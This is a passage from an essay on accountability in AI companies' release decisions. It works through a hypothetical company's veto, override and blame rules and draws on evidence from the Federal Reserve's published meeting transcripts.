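This is a good reason not to assume that investigating an organization's structure is kinder than investigating its people. But Thompson also thinks that investigators can trace who did what without punishing anyone. AI companies could separate the two after a near miss, when the most useful witnesses are often people who made a small mistake.

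### An example of how to divide the duties

Suppose a company called Ostler has built a model that finds flaws in software. Businesses want to use it to repair their systems, and criminals want to use it to break into them. Releasing the model too freely could do great harm, but so could keeping it from businesses.

Ostler's chief executive owns the decision, because no one else can both move the launch date and assign engineers to fix a problem. The chief executive can delay a release alone but needs consent from both a safety officer and a committee of three outside directors to launch one. The officer sends the raw test results straight to the committee, and the chief executive cannot dismiss the officer without the committee's approval.

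Ostler also has a trust with five trustees. If either the officer or the committee refuses a release, or does not answer within 30 days, the chief executive can ask the trust to allow it. Four trustees vote on these requests, and at least three must agree. The trust cannot allow a release if neither the officer nor the committee consents. The fifth trustee does not vote on these requests. This trustee reviews the approval chain every year, which is the job Thompson describes, and can demand that the company assign a missing duty to someone.

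The chief executive first proposes to sell the model to anyone. The safety officer refuses but writes that a sale to vetted businesses would be acceptable. The chief executive changes the plan, and the officer and the committee consent. The record names the chief executive as the decision's owner and shows that an objection changed the plan. If the release goes badly anyway, the chief executive must explain it to the full board.

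The table covers four ways things could go wrong. In each case, the chief executive has to explain the outcome, but other people may be more to blame for it.

| What happened | Who answers for the fault | What the others must explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone withheld evidence.** The committee's papers left out a failed test. | Whoever left it out, and the chief executive if they knew or should have known | The committee: why it did not compare the papers with the raw results |
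| **Someone overrode a warning.** The safety officer refused, but the trust allowed the release. | The trustees who voted for it, and the chief executive who asked them to | The safety officer: whether the warning was clear and specific. The committee: why it consented despite the warning |
| **A check was careless.** The safety officer approved test results that came from an older model. | The safety officer | The chief executive and the committee: whether they had reason to doubt the results |
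| **A justified release waited for months.** The committee kept refusing after the company had met its concerns. | The directors who refused | The chief executive: whether they went to the trust when the 30 days were up. The trustees: why they left the refusal in place |

These duties overlap, so several people can be at fault at once. If the committee's papers left out a failed test and no director opened the raw results, the person who hid the test is still fully to blame for hiding it, and the directors are to blame for consenting without checking the results. In the second case, the safety officer should suffer no penalty for refusing, even if the release turns out well.

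The fourth case is the hardest to judge because nobody can observe the attacks that an earlier release would have prevented. Ostler could ask the chief executive to estimate the harm from waiting when proposing a release, and ask anyone who vetoes it to respond to that estimate. A later inquiry could then at least establish whether the directors had considered that harm.

The model might also cause a kind of harm that nobody was assigned to check for. The chief executive would still have to explain it. If earlier incidents had revealed the gap, the trustee who reviews the approval chain would have to explain it too. Without that trustee, the officer, the committee and the voting trustees could all truthfully say that checking for the harm was not their job.

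The arrangement relies heavily on trustees who have little time. If they meet only a few times a year, they may know too little to overrule a safety officer and might simply trust the chief executive. Ostler would have to pay for a small staff who work only for the trust. Someone must still watch the trustees, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that no system has a last checker.

### How a record can change the discussion

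People may speak less freely when they know others will read what they said. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of the tapes had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all of them, with a five-year delay for future meetings. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

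Greenspan had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested this using software that sorts text into topics. After the change, members interacted less, relied more on prepared remarks and used more numbers.

The economy had also changed, which might explain some of this, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, which members can prepare for, the newer ones used more numbers and covered more topics. When it then discussed what to do, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

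Publicity thus seems to have made newer members better prepared but less willing to disagree. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Newer members became more influential, especially with Greenspan. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But they didn't measure whether the committee made better decisions. On a committee that reviews dangerous models, the harm from a lost objection could outweigh the benefit of better preparation.

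A record of unanimous votes can also conceal a lot of disagreement. Calomiris (2020) reports that Federal Reserve governors on the committee cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four of them after 1993. He thinks members now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Publishing transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, because the presidents of the regional reserve banks, who also vote on the committee, kept dissenting. They averaged about 4.6 dissents a year before 1994 and 3.6 afterwards, while the governors went from about 5.5 a year to one every five years.

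An AI company could get most of the benefit of a record without transcribing its meetings. Each committee member could write down a provisional view before the discussion, talk freely in private, and then sign a vote with reasons. A director who changed sides would have to explain why. Writing first would also make it harder for members to wait and see what the others think. Directors could still settle matters privately beforehand, but they would have to sign views they did not hold.

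### Time limits and overrides

Under SUBSAFE, a submarine stays in port until the objectors are satisfied. The same rule is usually right for a dangerous model, but it fails when waiting does harm.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a deadline for every stage of a dispute. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body. They also propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish their name and reasons. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

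Deadlines can be dangerous if they pressure the people doing the checking. The shipyard inspected the Thresher's joints only as far as it could without delaying the submarine, which sailed with a known problem. A missed deadline should therefore pass the decision to someone else and never count as consent. At Ostler, if the committee misses its deadline, the question goes to the trust, and the directors have to explain why they did not answer. An urgent repair for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting would need a deadline of hours instead of 30 days.

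An override also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a refusal. Once the chief executive has asked the trust to allow a release, the trustees decide last, like the king in Naumov and Tao's colonial example, so together they cannot say that somebody else would have blocked it. Because four trustees vote, an individual trustee may still be able to say so. This is an argument for giving the override to one named trustee.

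A single trustee, however, is easier to pressure or deceive than three. For a model that could do catastrophic harm, it is probably better to require three signatures and accept that each trustee will have a slightly better excuse if the decision goes wrong. In either case, the override should only allow a release that the chief executive has proposed and that the safety officer or the committee has approved, so that nobody can use it to launch a dangerous model alone.
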